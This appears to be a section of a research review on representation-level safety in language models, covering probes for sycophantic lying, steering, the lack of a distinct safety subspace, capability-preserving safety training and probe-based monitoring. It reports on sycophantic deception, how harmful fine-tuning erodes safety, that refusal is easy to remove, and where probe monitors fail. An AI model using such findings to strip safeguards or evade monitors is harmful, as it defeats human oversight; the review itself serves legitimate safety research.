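Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to move the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in their respective chat versions. Two Qwen models showed the same shift only when the researchers regularised the probes more strongly. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but post-training could have caused both independently.

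The steering experiment used Llama 8B and 1,024 factual questions. For each question, Ying and colleagues measured the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then shifted the activations at layer 15 along a truth direction. Directions specific to one dataset increased the difference by an average of 0.05, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, equivalent to raising the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5% or lowering them by about 7%. On questions where the model already favoured the correct answer most strongly, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11.

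The specific directions mostly worked by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one. One explanation Ying and colleagues offer is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, and the model uses only those specific ones. The choice of test may also matter, because factual questions suit directions fitted to facts. The direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one. The experiment is weak evidence that people could make a model more honest this way, because it measured factual confidence rather than lying and did not compare the truth directions with random ones of the same length.

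### Whether safety has its own subspace

The main evidence against a separate safety subspace comes from Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They studied the alignment update, which is the difference between a safety-trained model's weights and those of its base model, with one matrix of changes for each part of the network. A singular value decomposition ranks the directions in each matrix by how much of the change they account for. Some defences assume that the top directions encode safety and use them to filter later fine-tuning.

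To test that assumption, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each new update that lay in the top directions of the alignment update. Those directions contained about the same share of the harmful update as of the mathematics update, and no more of either than a random subspace of the same size. A safety subspace should have contained a larger share of the harmful update.

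The top directions affected behaviour more than random ones did. The table shows how much of the fine-tuned model's gain in mathematics and of its increase in harmfulness remained when only a quarter of the directions were kept. The percentages are rough, especially for mathematics, because they are calculated from scores rounded to two decimal places.

| Model | Mathematics, top directions | Mathematics, random | Harmfulness, top directions | Harmfulness, random |
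|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike. The results for the two smallest models fit that conclusion well. In the three larger models, choosing the top directions increased harmfulness more than it increased mathematical ability, which suggests some connection with safety. But in two of those three, the directions also carried a good deal of the mathematical ability, so they are far from specific to safety.

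Ponkshe and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on data that was one-fifth harmful, then tried to remove the harm by projecting the top alignment directions out of the update. Mathematical accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing the top directions lowered mathematical accuracy more than removing random directions did, and it didn't reduce harmfulness any faster.

They also compared updates directly, using a measure called mode subspace overlap. It takes the leading directions of two matrices, as the columns of Q_V and Q_W, and computes

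‖Q_VᵀQ_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and k_V and k_W are the numbers of directions. The result is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. For random subspaces in d dimensions, the expected value is max(k_V, k_W)/d. This baseline matters. Two planes in three-dimensional space that meet at a right angle share one line and have an overlap of 0.5, which sounds substantial but is less than the 0.67 expected by chance.

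The alignment and harmful updates were never the pair that overlapped most, in any layer of any model. If safety had its own subspace, they should have been, since one adds safety and the other removes it. In the main comparison, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. In the models that Ponkshe and colleagues trained only on safe answers, the safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one.

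### From weights to activations

These results are strong evidence against defences that filter weight updates, but weaker evidence against editing activations. An update uaᵀ adds the direction u to a layer's output in proportion to the input's component along a, while an update ubᵀ adds u in proportion to the component along b. The overlap measure compares only output directions, so it gives these two updates a score of 1, even though one could act on dangerous requests and the other on algebra. Shared output directions therefore don't prove that the behaviours are inseparable.

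Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the last generated token's activations for 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections. The activations for the two harmful collections did not always overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics, and the researchers found no distinct subspace for harmful prompts.

But a concept can be easy to read from the activations without appearing in their highest-variance directions. In the truthfulness data, true and false statements are thoroughly mixed along those directions, yet linear probes separate them almost perfectly. Two groups can also fill the same subspace and have different means. The overlap measure can't detect a difference in means, which is the difference LEACE and linear probes use.

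Ponkshe and colleagues say their findings are compatible with successful steering. Steering shows that a particular direction affects behaviour in one version of a model, at one layer and for certain prompts. They dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes safety alone and continues to do so after more training. Even if that claim is false, safety could still be separable from capability for a given model version, layer and set of prompts.

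### Protecting capability during safety training

A developer can make use of such partial separation without finding a safety subspace at all. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, identify directions that matter to general capability and keep safety training away from them. Each training step moves the weights against a gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. If U contains perpendicular unit vectors spanning the gradients for a few general tasks, their method replaces the safety gradient g with

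g − UUᵀg.

A small step changes a task's loss by roughly the dot product of the step and the task's gradient, so a step perpendicular to that gradient leaves the loss almost unchanged. In the main experiments, U has only two columns, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, each estimated from about 200 examples. The table compares the original models with models after two-stage safety training (supervised examples followed by preference training), with and without the projection.

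| Benchmark (%) | Qwen2.5 7B, original | Safety training | With projection | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat (safety) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
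| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

Sun and colleagues report that the projection raised the average gain over the original model from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama. These averages exaggerate the benefit. They are means of the percentage changes on ten benchmarks, so SimpleQA influences them heavily because its starting scores are tiny. It accounts for 7.5 of Qwen's 8.8-point improvement. For Llama it contributes 15.8 points, more than the entire improvement of 13.2, so results on the other nine benchmarks together became slightly worse.

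The recovery in instruction following is better evidence. Qwen regained almost all the instruction-following ability it had lost in ordinary safety training, with little change in safety. Llama regained over half, but its scores fell on the two safety benchmarks in the table and rose on two others. Some of the damage from safety training is therefore avoidable, but safety and instruction following still conflict to some extent.

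The directions that need protection also move during training, so a method that relies on local separation has to keep measuring it. With preference training alone, Qwen scored 3.35% on SimpleQA when Sun and colleagues re-estimated U every five steps. When they kept the original U throughout, it scored 1.50%, about the same as without any projection.

The number of directions also affects both safety and usefulness. *Subspace Control* (2026) varied the size of the subspace that a safety update could use. With 64 dimensions, the model kept its usefulness but gained little safety. 192 dimensions gave the best balance, and using 512 or more made both worse.

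### Starting from interpretable features

In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) look for safety directions with a sparse autoencoder. This network learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, ideally with one recognisable concept per direction. They select the directions whose strength differs most between safe and unsafe answers and use them as the starting point for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small, low-rank change to a model's weights.

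Part of the motivation also applies to LEACE. Comparing safe and unsafe answers gives one difference in means, and so one direction. If safety involves five independent directions, the comparison misses four. Wang and colleagues prove that a good enough dictionary can recover all of them if it keeps concepts separate.

On Gemma-2-9B, their method made 99.6% of responses safe while training a number of parameters equal to 0.19% of the model's total. The figure was 92.4% for ordinary LoRA and 92.2% for retraining all the weights. The average score on four capability tests was 0.404 with their method, 0.350 with ordinary LoRA and 0.313 with full retraining. The capability advantage over LoRA was much smaller in the other two models, at 0.366 against 0.362 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.670 against 0.652 in Llama 3.1 8B. These tests cover science, common sense and reading, so they would not show whether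 a model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

The results show that the selected directions are a good starting point for training, but they don't show that safety stays inside them. Wang and colleagues report that the subspace shifts during training. When they added a penalty to keep the activations inside it, Gemma-2-2B's safety rate fell from 96.8% to 95.2%.

### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

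Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, aims to teach a model a new task without an unwanted trait. During fine-tuning, it projects the unwanted concept's subspace out of the activations. The training signal also passes through the projection, so the model can't improve at the task by using the removed directions.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) retested this method in nine setups, each with one trait to learn and one to avoid. In one setup, the training data was reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. This tests separation well because a method that prevents all learning will also fail to teach French.

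On average, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than the best alternatives, although the confidence intervals were wide. Preventative steering, which uses persona vectors during training as described above, did better. So did Riché and colleagues' own method, which trains a small add-on to produce the unwanted trait, attaches it while the model learns the task, and then discards it. Because the add-on already supplies the trait, training pushes the model less toward learning it.

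No method separated the traits completely. The methods that most strongly suppressed the unwanted trait generally taught less of the wanted one. One version of the add-on method preserved the wanted trait about as well as ordinary fine-tuning, but it was less effective at suppressing the unwanted one. Riché and colleagues also found large differences between setups, so success with one pair of traits is weak evidence of success with another.

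### Reserving a direction in advance

Separate directions would be easier to find if the model had been trained to have them. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* describes an extra training penalty that pulls labelled examples of a concept towards a direction chosen in advance. The experiments used a small network that compresses colours into four or five numbers and reconstructs them, with red as the concept. About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough.

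Projecting out the red component at inference time damaged the network's reconstruction of red but not of unrelated colours. Each colour's reconstruction error closely followed its similarity to red, as the geometry predicts (R² = 0.99). Permanently deleting the weights that read from and wrote to the same dimension was less selective. It also damaged cyan, the opposite of red, and R² fell to 0.37, evidently because the network used that dimension for other colours too.

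The remedy was to push every colour away from the reserved dimension early in training, and only later draw red into it. Deleting the weights then removed red without measurable harm to other colours, and R² rose to 0.98. Giving a concept a known location was enough for a reversible edit, but permanent removal required that nothing else use that location. Nobody has tried the method in a transformer, where attention and later layers might rebuild the concept elsewhere. Applying it to honesty or sycophancy would also require labels for those concepts, which are much harder to define than red.

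### The evidence each use needs

Monitoring requires the least separation, because a probe that only reads activations can't damage a skill, even one that shares the same directions. The model also doesn't need to use the information that the probe reads. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) used a linear classifier at a single layer to tell safe from unsafe content in eight domains and 16 languages other than English, and found it more robust than safeguards that rely on generated or evaluated text.

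A monitor needs to work on lies unlike those in its training data, and its accuracy on familiar examples is a poor guide to whether it will. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements. Probes from layer 4 onwards classified such statements almost perfectly, but those between layers 4 and 10 systematically labelled true negated statements as false and false ones as true. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Probes also need to be checked again after the model is trained further, because post-training can move the directions they depend on.

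False alarms matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 8.5% of answers are sycophantic, as in the Llama 70B experiment, about 63% of the flags are correct. If only one answer in a thousand is sycophantic, fewer than 2% of the flags are correct.

To test whether a model relies on a trait, researchers must erase the trait while the model runs, with the same checks and controls as in amnesic probing. Ying and colleagues applied LEACE only to stored activations, so their results show which kinds of truth share directions, but not which of those directions the model needs to answer truthfully.

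Showing that an edit changes behaviour as intended requires the most evidence. The edit has to change what the model does on new tasks, preserve its skills, avoid making it refuse harmless requests, and last through later training. It doesn't have to erase all information about the trait, and often shouldn't, because a model may need to recognise a harmful request in order to decline it. Researchers have found that refusal depends on very few directions. This compactness makes a safety trait easy to study, but also easy to remove.
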